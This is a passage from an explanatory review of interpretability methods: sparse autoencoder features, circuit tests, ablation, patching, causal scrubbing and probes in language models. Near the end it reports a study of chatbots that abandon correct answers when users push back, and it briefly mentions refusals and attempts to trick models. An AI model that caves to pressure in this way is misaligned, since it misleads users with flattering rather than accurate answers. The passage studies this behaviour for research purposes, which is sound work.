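Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect SAE features that detect words rather than reasoning. Reasoning can take many forms, so its activity may be spread over many directions, while a cue such as "wait" stays the same. SAE training penalises activity. In their simplified model, the penalty subtracts a fixed amount from every feature's activation and sets activations below that amount to zero. Suppose the cue adds a vector of length 1 along a single direction, and the reasoning adds a vector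 of the same length spread over 100 perpendicular directions, at about 0.1 each. A penalty that removes 0.3 from each direction leaves 0.7 of the cue and almost nothing of the reasoning. Training a real SAE is more complicated, so this makes the word explanation more plausible but doesn't prove it.

They also steered one model with three of the features. They call the changes in accuracy "minimal", but steering with one feature cut the model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 37.9% to 13.6%. GPQA questions have four options, so this is worse than guessing. The model probably often failed to give a usable answer. The drop doesn't show that the feature represents reasoning, since strong enough steering in any direction can damage a model.

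The simpler explanation held for the features with large effects in the first test, which respond to particular words rather than represent reasoning. The evidence that the other features don't represent reasoning is weaker. Ma and colleagues also point out that a model's reasoning may be spread over many features, which these tests would not detect.

### The coffee feature and the coffin feature

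Some explanations of features do well in tests. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had used SAEs to find millions of features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, that many were interpretable, and that researchers could use them to steer the model. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce the main results on Llama 3.1 8B. They used publicly available SAEs whose features came with descriptions written by a language model.

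One feature in layer 18 had the description "mentions of coffee and related terms". It activated on words such as "coffee" and "espresso" in an English text, and on the corresponding words in German and Japanese translations. A feature that responded only to the spelling of the English word would not have activated on the Japanese. Ronge and colleagues also wrote sentences at four levels of relatedness to coffee, and the feature's activity rose with each level.

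Steering also gave the expected results. The model normally continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but it wrote about coffee when the researchers amplified the coffee feature. When they suppressed it, the model no longer responded with coffee to a prompt about a Brazilian crop that Swedes have at breakfast. The explanation passed these tests, although the feature missed a few terms, such as "ristretto". Features for sadness, lists and phrases like "would have" also behaved as described.

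Another feature, in layer 29, had the description "references to coffee" but was also active on "coffin". Ronge and colleagues gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model normally continued with "coffin", but when they suppressed the feature, it wrote "casket" instead, so it could still refer to the object. The feature evidently responds to the letters "coff", not to references to coffee. A feature for Morocco turned out to respond to "mor", including in "morsel".

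Steering was fragile in other cases. Amplifying a tennis feature made the model name soccer as its favourite sport at one strength and tennis at twice that strength. Amplifying a pigeon feature made it name the American robin as an example of a bird. A feature for the health effects of coffee made it mention coffee at a strength of 5 and tea at 6, and by 8 the grammar had begun to break down. Each result comes from a single short continuation, so some of the odd ones may be due to chance.

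Descriptions also did a poor job of distinguishing features. Layer 18 had five features about coffee, and the researchers wrote a list of ten terms to match each description. The intended feature was the most active on only two of the five lists. One feature supposedly about climate change was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

Ronge and colleagues hand-picked their examples, so the examples don't show how common each kind of failure is. Their results support a narrower claim, that some features have a clear meaning and reliable effects but a researcher can't tell which ones from their descriptions.

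The problem may be the descriptions more than the features. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that when a different method chooses the labels, SAE features steer a model about as well as LoRA, a way of retraining it that takes little compute. This would fit the coffin case, where the feature behaved consistently and only its description was wrong.

### Are features the basic units?

Even a feature with an accurate description may not be one of the units the model computes with. Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find a unique and complete list of features that can't be divided further. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether the list is complete and its features indivisible.

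The first test added features from a larger SAE (1,536 features) to a smaller one (768 features), both trained on GPT-2 Small. If a feature captures something the smaller SAE lacks, adding it should improve the SAE's reconstruction of the model's activations. If the smaller SAE already has an equivalent feature, the reconstruction should get worse, because it then includes the same thing twice. In the larger SAE, 657 features had no close match in the smaller one, including a feature for the phrase "make sure". Adding such features tended to improve reconstruction, which showed that the smaller SAE's set of features was incomplete.

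A larger SAE could fix that, but it creates another problem. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six features, one for each colour and shape, so a blue square activates two. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. SAE training rewards having few active features, so it favours the nine combinations even though colour and shape are more basic.

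To see if this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of a first one. The second SAE split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words beginning with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

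The parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the features' directions, so the Einstein feature may contain something that its parts don't. A vector can also equal a sum of others even if the model never computes it that way. But the two tests together count against the hope that some size of SAE will give the one correct list of features, at least in the small models Leask and colleagues studied. They recommend choosing the size that suits the task.

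### How do small networks multiply in a group?

The best-documented dispute about a circuit concerns tiny networks that multiply operations in a mathematical group. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the six symmetries of an equilateral triangle, which are three rotations (by 0, 120 and 240 degrees) and three reflections. Multiplying two operations means finding the single operation with the same effect as doing one after the other, so two turns of 120 degrees make one turn of 240 degrees. The researchers mostly trained networks on a larger group, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, but the triangle is enough to explain both algorithms they proposed.

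Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks use matrices, which are grids of numbers that can represent operations such as rotations. The network first looks up a matrix for each of its two inputs, *a* and *b*. It multiplies these to get the matrix for the combined operation. It then scores each possible answer *c* by multiplying the result by the matrix that undoes *c* and adding up the numbers on the diagonal, a sum called the trace:

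score(c) = trace(matrix of a × matrix of b × matrix that undoes c)

For the triangle, the matrices can be 2 by 2. If *c* is correct, undoing it returns the triangle to its starting position and the trace is 2. The trace is −1 if *c* is wrong by a rotation and 0 if it is wrong by a reflection, so the correct answer always gets the highest score.

Chughtai and colleagues had good evidence for this. In their main network, scores of this kind from just two sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the 120 outputs. Removing everything else from the outputs did not hurt the network's performance.

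Stander and colleagues (2024) studied the same task and proposed a different algorithm, in which each neuron's activity depends on where one object ends up. If the positions of the triangle's corners are numbered 1, 2 and 3, one neuron might detect whether the combined operation moves a corner from 1 to 3. Its two inputs depend only on the position to which the first operation moves the corner at 1, and the position from which the second operation moves a corner to 3. If these positions are the same, the inputs cancel and the neuron stays inactive. If they differ, the neuron can become active and lower the score of every answer that moves 1 to 3.

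When a triangle is turned by 120 degrees twice, the first turn moves the corner at 1 to 2 and the second moves it from 2 to 3, so the neuron for "1 to 3" is inactive. The neurons for "1 to 1" and "1 to 2" count against the operations that make those moves. This leaves only the turn of 240 degrees and the reflection that swaps 1 and 3, and neurons for the other positions distinguish between them. The operations that send 1 to the same place form a set called a coset, and each neuron treats all members of such a set alike.

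Stander and colleagues supported the coset account with interventions on the network. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated the interventions on a network where they knew the account couldn't be true, and the results again seemed to support it. The interventions might have ruled out a bad explanation, but Stander and colleagues' results were only weak evidence for the coset account.

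Wu and colleagues then found a pattern in the weights that neither earlier paper had reported. If we draw an arrow from the centre of the triangle to each corner, every symmetry's matrix moves these three arrows onto one another. Each neuron's weights follow such arrows. The weights therefore come from the entries of a matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues had said, and depend only on where an arrow goes, as Stander and colleagues had said. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's weights for one input have both properties exactly when they follow an arrow in this way.

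A complete circuit has a neuron for every pair of arrows, which makes nine for the triangle. If the arrows have length 1, their formula for the circuit's output simplifies to:

score(c) = constant − 1.5 × the sum over all arrows b of max(0, a · (Mb − b))

Here *a* is a fixed direction the network has learned, and M is the matrix for the difference between *c* and the correct answer. If *c* is correct, M leaves every arrow in place and the score does not fall. If *c* is wrong, for almost any direction *a*, at least one arrow moves further along *a* and the score falls.

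This filled the gaps in both accounts. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how the neurons multiply matrices, and Stander and colleagues gave conditions so loose that many networks could meet them and still give wrong answers. The arrows also explained an old puzzle about why networks learn one kind of matrix for the larger group much more often than another kind of the same size. The smallest set of arrows has 5 members for the common kind and 10 for the rare one, so a circuit needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

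All of these explanations could still have been plausible accounts made up after the fact, so Wu and colleagues turned them into proofs about the networks' accuracy. They first built an idealised network that follows an explanation exactly, and calculated the correct answer's lead over the next highest-scoring answer. They then calculated how far the real network's outputs could be from the idealised ones. Wherever the lead is larger than this distance, the real network must also be correct. A false explanation can only weaken the guarantee, not make it false, because a poor match to the real network increases the distance.

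They did this for 100 networks trained on the larger group, all of which were correct on every possible input. The coset explanation guaranteed an accuracy of 0% for every network. The arrow explanation guaranteed 50.4% on average, in about a third of the time it took to check every input. Its guarantee was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the rest. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks lacked the full arrow structure. Among the 55% of networks that had it, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

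A guarantee of 0% doesn't refute the coset explanation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have made overly pessimistic assumptions when they turned it into a proof, and all the networks they examined had the properties that the two earlier papers described. Both earlier explanations were therefore narrowed to correct but incomplete descriptions of single neurons. The arrow explanation held up for about half of the networks, and how the others work is undecided. Lan and colleagues use this dispute to argue that researchers should keep reviewing findings after publication.

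### Two methods that failed their controls

In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) studied how language models represent abstraction, such as the fact that a Labradoodle is a dog. They tried two established methods and report that both failed.

In the first method, researchers interpret attention, the weights that determine how much information a model moves from one token position to another. If a component attends strongly from "Labradoodle" to "dog", they may conclude that it represents the relation between the two words. That conclusion assumes that the activation at the position of "dog" still stands for "dog" in later layers. Abdelhalim and colleagues found that by the middle layers, activations pointed in quite different directions from the vectors for the original words. When they shuffled those vectors or added noise, the attention patterns still looked linguistically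 meaningful.

The second finding is more damaging, because a picture that looks sensible for any input can't support an explanation. The change of direction shows less, since an activation can change direction and still carry information about its word. Abdelhalim and colleagues give no figures for either result, so it's hard to tell how serious the problem is.

The second method tries to predict a word's properties from the vector that represents it in BERT. The properties come from lists that psychologists have compiled. Researchers often take a high score to mean that the model knows these properties. As a control, Abdelhalim and colleagues shuffled the properties among the words. They also calculated the best score the method could reach, by predicting each list from itself:

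| List of properties | Real properties | Shuffled properties | Random numbers | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Buchanan | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Binder | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

The first two rows measure how well the method picks out a word's properties, and the third is a correlation. Abdelhalim and colleagues write that shuffled properties scored nearly as well as real ones, but in their results the shuffled properties scored less than half as well on every list. The control shows that a good part of the score comes from the structure of the lists, such as how many properties each word has. The gap between the real and shuffled scores suggests that the vectors also contain some information about meaning.

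In another control, which bears more directly on abstraction, the researchers replaced the correct categories in the McRae list with random ones, so that a dog might no longer be an animal. The score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23, so they evidently can't use the method to determine whether BERT represents categories correctly. But categories may make up only a small share of the list, in which case the score couldn't have fallen much anyway. It is therefore still unclear how these models represent abstraction.

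### Do neurons mix unrelated concepts?

Work on SAEs is based on an older explanation that single neurons are hard to interpret because they mix unrelated concepts. Leask and colleagues present this as the standard view, and some of the evidence fits it. For example, one neuron was active both on "Wednesday" and in a sentence about Philadelphia.

But the answer may depend on whether researchers count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. A neuron that is positive for one concept and negative for another would look like a mixture if both were counted together, even if each sign had a single clear meaning.

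The poor results for GPT-4's explanations are also inconclusive, because a neuron with one main function can be weakly active on many other things, and Huang and colleagues counted all of that activity as errors. A more informative test would use separate explanations for a neuron's positive and negative activations and check each on new text, at every level of activity. The intervention test would then show whether the weak activations affect the model's output or are mostly noise.

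## What can ablation and patching refute, and when do they mislead?

To find out whether a neuron's weak activations matter, a researcher has to change them, usually by ablation or patching, and see whether the model's output changes. What these methods can refute depends on what she removes and what she compares it with.

A component is necessary for a behaviour if ablating it stops the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour continues after ablating everything else. Its effect is specific if the same intervention on a random component or direction of the same size has less effect.

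A component can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose a component keeps all of a model's activations in their normal range. Ablating it will stop the model from closing brackets, so it is necessary for closing brackets but not specific to it. If two components can each do a job alone, each is sufficient but not necessary.

### The indirect-object circuit

Researchers have run these tests most often on a circuit in GPT-2 Small. Given "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom handed the ball to", the model predicts "Anna", the indirect object. Kevin Wang and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a few groups of attention heads do this by finding the two names, detecting which one occurs twice and predicting the other. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11, called name movers, use this signal to attend to the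 other name and copy it to the end.

Wang and colleagues measured success by the logit difference between the two names. In the full model this difference averages about 3.5, which makes the correct name about 33 times as probable as the wrong one. When they ablated everything outside the circuit, 87% of the difference remained. This was evidence that the circuit is sufficient, but the figure depends on how the ablation is done.

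### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

Ablating a component means replacing its activation with something else. Zero ablation replaces it with zero, mean ablation with the component's average activation over a set of prompts, and resampling ablation with the component's activation on another prompt. Resampling ablation is therefore a form of activation patching.

Suppose a component outputs 10 when the repeated name comes first and 12 when it comes second, so later components normally receive only these two numbers. Zero ablation gives them 0 and mean ablation gives them 11, and either may disrupt them because neither normally occurs. Resampling gives them 10 or 12, but the number no longer depends on the current prompt. If the model still does the task after resampling, it didn't need the component's information about the prompt.

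*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, recommends resampling because it most directly tests what researchers usually mean when they call a component unimportant. They mean that the component carries no information relevant to the task, not that deleting it would leave the model unharmed.

However, resampling and averaging both preserve anything that is the same on every prompt. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show how this can change which circuit is correct. They used tiny networks compiled from a program rather than trained, so the algorithm is known. One network computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which doesn't vary between inputs. Resampling preserves this information, so the connection seems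 unnecessary, but zero ablation destroys it and the network fails.

An earlier study scored three automatic methods for finding circuits against a list of the connections needed under zero ablation. The methods used resampling or an approximation of it, so they were solving a different problem, and none fully recovered the list. When Miller and colleagues replaced the list with the connections needed under resampling, and made all three methods work on connections, all three recovered the new list perfectly.

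For the indirect-object task, Wang and colleagues replaced activations with averages over prompts that contain three different names. This ablation kept the information that leads the model to predict a name next. Zero ablation, despite its side effects, is the better choice for someone who also wants to explain that part.

### One circuit, many scores

Miller and colleagues repeated the 87% test with small changes. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections but had ablated whole components. Ablating the connections instead gave substantially higher scores. Replacing activations with resampled values gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, although when connections were ablated, the difference could have been due to chance. Ablating at every token position, instead of only where the circuit called for it, also lowered the scores.

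The percentage of the model's logit difference that a circuit recovers also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher percentages by calculating one for each prompt first.

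The version that best matched the original claim, with connections and specific token positions, had a median well over 100%, meaning that the circuit preferred the correct name more strongly than the whole model does. A score above 100% is no better than 100%, because the circuit is supposed to reproduce the model. A circuit can overshoot by leaving out parts that work against the behaviour, such as the GPT-2 heads that lower the score of the correct name. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a more extreme case, a circuit for one kind of ambiguous sentence with a logit difference about 3.5 times the full model's.

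Scores on individual prompts varied so much that some reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matches the model on average but differs from it on many prompts, so an average near 100% can't show that the circuit works the way the model does. A low score can refute the circuit only after the researcher has said which ablation the claim is about.

### Formal tests of circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turned these ideas into statistical tests with fixed pass marks. It applied them to two circuits in compiled networks and four that researchers had discovered in trained networks: the indirect-object circuit, one that continues repeated text (induction), one that predicts that a war ended in a later year than it began, and one that completes Python documentation.

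Three of the tests were strict:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the prompts, give or take 10 percentage points.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should have no relation to the full model's performance.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path added to it.

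The compiled circuits gave the expected results. None of the discovered circuits passed the equivalence test. The induction circuit passed the independence and minimality tests, the documentation circuit passed only minimality, and the indirect-object and year circuits failed all three tests. A pass on equivalence or independence means only that the test found no difference, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their tests miss a difference that exists.

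The four circuits did much better in comparisons with random sets of connections. The indirect-object and year circuits reproduced the model more faithfully than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Removing any of the four did more damage than removing equally many random connections from the rest of the model. But about half of the connections in the year circuit, and a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit, could be removed without making the circuit less faithful. These results support a weaker version of the claim that these circuits do the tasks. The circuits contain important parts of the mechanism, but they also include some unnecessary connections and probably leave out some of what the model uses.

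Necessity tests can mislead. For the indirect-object and year circuits, removing the circuit seemed to do more damage than removing the entire model when the researchers patched in activations from a slightly altered prompt, but not when they used zeros. In the indirect-object task, patching every activation gives the model's answer to the altered prompt, which may favour neither name. Removing only the circuit may leave the opposing heads in place, and these could push the answer towards the wrong name. Shi and colleagues attribute the result to artefacts of the test data and conclude that damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

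### Causal scrubbing

Keeping a circuit and ablating the rest can show that the circuit contains the right parts, but an explanation usually also describes what each part computes. Causal scrubbing tests both. The researcher makes every replacement that would be harmless if the explanation were true, all at once, and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

Suppose a small network receives three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is greater than 3. According to the explanation, component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the two results, and C is irrelevant. One round of the test goes like this:

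1. Pick an input at random, such as (5, 6, 7). The correct answer is yes.
2. Start at the output and work backwards. D only has to carry the answer, so pick another input with the answer yes, such as (8, 0, 4).
3. In that input, the first number is above 3 and the second isn't. For A, pick any input whose first number is above 3, such as (4, 9, 1). For B, pick any whose second number isn't, such as (2, 1, 6).
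4. Wherever the explanation calls something irrelevant, use a random input. This applies to C, and to the second and third numbers that A receives.
5. Calculate the output from this mixture and compare it with the correct answer for (5, 6, 7).

The researcher repeats this many times. If the explanation is true, the network will do as well as before, even though almost nothing in it now comes from the original input. If A really checks whether the first number is above 6, replacing 8 with 4 will change its activation and the network will make mistakes.

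Redwood Research used the method on induction heads, which help a model continue text that has occurred before. Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", which the model splits into "D", "urs" and "ley". When "urs" appears again, an induction head attends to the token that followed it the first time, "ley", and copies it.

In the standard account, a head in the first layer marks each position with the token before it. The induction head in the second layer then compares a query from the current token, "urs", with a key at each earlier position. The query matches the key at the position marked "urs", and the head copies the value there, which comes from that position's own token, "ley".

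*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes how Redwood tested this account in a model with two layers. Giving the induction heads unrelated text raised the model's prediction error from 0.160 to 0.213. The researchers then let the heads use only the information that the explanation called relevant, and measured how much of the 0.053 increase this avoided. They scrubbed the inputs to the query, the key and the value separately and then together:

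| Explanation | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds what the first-layer heads contribute through their average attention to the current and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also lets the query and key use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also keeps four first-layer heads entirely intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
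| Like the third row, but the query also uses three of those heads as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

Each part of the standard account looked tolerable on its own, but the combined errors left only 35%. This result narrowed the account. Induction heads do look for an earlier match, but in this model they use information from several routes and compare more than one token. Some of the researchers who first described induction heads guessed roughly the right figure when they heard about the experiment, so they evidently didn't consider their account complete.

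The later rows need some caution because Redwood chose each refinement after seeing where the previous version fell short. Letting more information through also tends to raise the score, and an explanation that called everything relevant would get 100%. Redwood therefore preferred the last version, which makes more specific claims, to the one that scored 91%. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) describe a related method in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, which tests whether a behaviour depends on a particular set of paths through a model. They used it to refine an explanation of induction heads as well.

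Causal scrubbing can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data. If every first number above 3 were also even, A could be checking for even numbers and the explanation would still pass. The method can also overrate an explanation that omits the parts working against a behaviour, as with circuits that score over 100%.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, later wrote that its core contribution was negative results about interpretability, and that these led the team to abandon such work within months. He suspects that few people adopted the method partly because it makes their explanations look bad. He also thinks nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of anything in a non-toy model. Another researcher replied that explanations of how small networks do modular arithmetic had held up quite well under a similar test, which is compatible with his view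 because those networks are toy models.

### The subspace illusion

A patch can have exactly the predicted effect through a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen when researchers patch a single direction and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (a, b). The first is 1 when the repeated name comes first and −1 when it comes second, but nothing later in the model depends on it. Changing the second would change the answer, but it is 0 on every prompt. This activation therefore plays no part in how the model does the task.

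Patching along a direction v, a vector of length 1, gives the target activation the source's value along v and leaves everything else unchanged:

patched = target + (source · v − target · v) × v

Let v be the diagonal unit vector (1, 1)/√2. The source (1, 0) and the target (−1, 0) have values 1/√2 and −1/√2 along v, so the difference is √2. Multiplying √2 by v gives (1, 1), and adding this to the target gives (0, 1).

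The second number is now 1, so the answer changes. The diagonal patch uses variation in the first number, which has no effect on the answer, to change the second, which otherwise never varies. Patching the whole activation would give (1, 0) and leave the answer unchanged, and patching either number alone would also leave it unchanged. A researcher who ran only the diagonal patch would naturally be misled into concluding that the direction carries the position of the repeated name.

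This can easily happen in real models. The block of neurons in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small has 3,072 activations, which the model compresses into 768 numbers before passing them on, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the block can't affect anything later. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this block to the indirect-object task. Makelov and colleagues used optimisation to search the block for the direction that, when patched, best made the model behave as if the two names were swapped. They did the same in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to and passes on.

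| What they patched | Fall in the logit difference | Answers that switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole block of neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| The best direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of that direction that can affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the whole block made the model slightly more confident in the correct name, but patching one direction inside it removed nearly half of the logit difference. Removing the part of that direction that can't influence the output eliminated most of this effect. In the residual stream, patching one direction had about the same effect as patching the whole stream, as one would expect if the model uses that direction.

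The same problem affects fact editing. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used patching to find where a model stores facts, then changed individual facts by editing the weights there. Their edit makes a layer add a fixed vector to its output, in proportion to how far its input points in one direction. Hase and colleagues later found that such edits also work in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to such an edit, so an edit, like a patch, can work by activating an unused route. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the model stores the fact.

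### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed the optimisation method, object to the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they argue that the effects are facts about how networks represent things, and that the definition also covers directions that are obviously genuine.

Wu and colleagues use an example from Makelov and colleagues, a network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden numbers are (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second plus the third. The third number carries the signal. If x is 1 and the researcher patches in the third number from a run where x is 5, the output becomes 5. But part of the third number's direction can't affect the output, because raising the third number by 2 and lowering the second by 1 changes nothing. When Wu and colleagues removed that part and patched with what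 remained, the output was only 1.8. If such a drop were enough to call a direction an illusion, this one would be called an illusion even though it carries the signal.

The output of 1.8 depends on the length of the remaining vector, which is about 0.45. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, which gives an output of 5 here, so the genuine direction passes, although rescaling would make the problem worse according to a footnote in the reply. The misleading direction, which combines the first two numbers, also passes. Only one direction affects this network's output, so the test can't distinguish genuine directions from misleading ones here. Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in so small a network.

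Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. They consider a direction that switches 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything, since they often see rates around 85% in their own work. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components usually send the same signal. One component can therefore have a large effect without outweighing the others, and three that each had an effect of nearly 50% would together reliably change the answer.

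Both sides agree that such patches can change the output. The most informative figure about how the model normally does the task is the −8% from patching the whole block, although two genuine signals could be cancelling out. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because their results suggest that a similar direction exists in nearly every such block between two components that communicate. Either way, a successful patch along one direction doesn't show that the model relies on it.

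### Backup components

An ablation that changes little can also mislead researchers into concluding that the component was unimportant. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues, who found that when they ablated a component of a large language model, later components that had been inactive could compensate for it.

In an invented example, component A contributes 3 to the logit difference and component B contributes nothing. If A is missing, B contributes 2.5. Ablating A alone lowers the difference from 3 to 2.5, so A seems to account for a sixth of the behaviour. Ablating B alone has no effect. Only ablating both brings the difference to 0. The mouse experiments described earlier followed the same logic.

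Another solution is to ablate only the connection from A to the output. B still receives A's normal signal and stays inactive, so the difference falls by the full 3. This measures A's direct contribution in ordinary use, while ablating A everywhere measures how well the model performs without it.

Testing combinations soon becomes impractical. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs, and a behaviour may have more than one backup. To address this, Wang and colleagues tried to include redundant heads in their circuit and checked that the circuit and the model responded similarly when they removed parts of both. Nobody has done this for most components, so finding that ablating a component changes nothing refutes the claim that the model needs it, but not the claim that the model normally uses it.

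### Properties that can be read but not used

Ablation can also test whether a model uses the information that a probe finds. Two studies from 2026 did this with unusual care.

In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) studied chatbots that give up a correct answer when the user objects. They asked eight models factual questions, then pushed back in several ways, such as expressing doubt or appealing to an expert. A flip is a switch from a correct answer to a wrong one.

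The researchers took questions on which a model flipped its answer under some kinds of pressure but not others, and averaged the difference between its activations in the two cases to get a direction. Comparing answers to the same question kept the direction from simply tracking question difficulty. They then scored how well the direction predicted flips on held-out questions. Before collecting any data, they had set a minimum AUROC of 0.70, and the direction also had to beat directions built from shuffled labels.

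They ablated the direction at every layer in three models and tested them on new questions:

| Model | AUROC | Flips before ablation | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

The direction in the smallest model clearly outperformed shuffled labels, but ablating it had no detectable effect. A researcher who required only statistical significance would have reported it as a discovery. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, ablation prevented about a quarter of the flips.

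Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a probe's quality predicts whether its direction matters causally, but three models from two families are too few to establish this. The interval for the smallest model includes a fall of 4.8 points, so its direction might matter just as much. The Llama result does rule out a fall that large, but 13% of Llama's answers got stuck in repetition, with or without the ablation. Aamir and Bin Adil also predict that ablating a fourth direction, which scored 0.720 in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, will do nothing, but they have not tested this.

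The positive result also needs a better specificity test. Aamir and Bin Adil used as their control the direction that failed in the smallest model, but a different model might be less sensitive to ablation. Ablating a direction built from shuffled labels in the 7-billion-parameter model itself would be a more convincing control. The evidence so far supports the claim that this direction contributes to flips in one model, and that most of the behaviour has some other cause.

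Eftekharizadeh's study of the "expert" cue shows that information can be easy to read from a model's activations even when erasing the direction it is read from has little effect on the output. In Llama 3.2 3B, the fitted directions accounted for about 95% of the difference in activations between prompts in which the expert named different options. Erasing the relevant direction changed the model's next-word prediction by only 0.28% as much as changing the cue itself did, and this was the largest such effect in the study. In the 1-billion-parameter version, the cue changed answers less than half as often but was almost as easy to read.

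Eftekharizadeh also patched activations from the stage where a model answers into the stage where it explains its answer. This moved the prediction by 0.194 on the study's scale, while activations from a prompt where the expert had named a different option moved it by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect came from inserting foreign activations, whichever option the expert had named, so the 0.194 shift is little evidence that the explanation uses the cue.

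Giving a control direction the same length as the real one also doesn't guarantee edits of equal size. Erasing a direction removes the part of the activation that lies along it, which may be large for one direction and tiny for the other. In the one model that passed Eftekharizadeh's criterion, the edits along the real direction were about three times as large as those along the scrambled-label direction and about twelve times as large as those along a random one. Researchers should therefore report how much each intervention changed the activations, not just the length of the vector.

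### Which evidence fits which claim?

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, applies computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between association, intervention and counterfactuals to a model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe predicts refusals from a layer's activations, researchers can say that refusal is readable there. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they can say the intervention works under the conditions they tested, but not yet that they have found the refusal mechanism or that the intervention will work against new ways of tricking the model. A counterfactual claim concerns a single case, such as which change would have made the model refuse a particular request that it granted.

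The table applies the same approach to the claims in this section. Each kind of evidence holds only for prompts like those tested.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The activations contain the property | A probe that works on new data and beats shuffled labels | Shuffled labels do as well |
| Training put the property there | The same probe does worse on networks with random weights | Random networks do as well |
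| The model can't do the task without this component | Ablating it stops the behaviour, and ablating similar components does less | The behaviour continues, even if only because of a backup |
| The model normally uses this component | Ablating its direct connections, or ablating it together with its backups, changes the behaviour | Neither has an effect, and the same test detects a component known to matter |
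| This circuit can do the task alone | The circuit matches the model on individual prompts, under an ablation chosen in advance | Scores far below or far above 100% |
| The model uses this direction to carry the property | A patch along it works, shuffled-label directions with equally large edits do less, and patching the whole component has a similar effect | The effect depends on a part of the direction that can't reach the output |
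| Each part computes what the explanation says | Performance survives all the permitted replacements at once, including on data that separates properties that usually occur together | Performance falls when the replacements are combined |
| A particular change would have altered this answer | Making that change while the model processes the same prompt | The answer stays the same |

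## Can an explanation predict the next experiment?

A good explanation should let people predict what will happen under a change nobody has tried yet. If a chatbot makes a coding error because a variable has a misleading name, someone who knows this should be able to predict that renaming the variable will remove the error. Researchers call this property counterfactual simulatability. By Bayes' rule, a correct prediction supports the explanation to the extent that the outcome is more probable if the explanation is true than if it is false.

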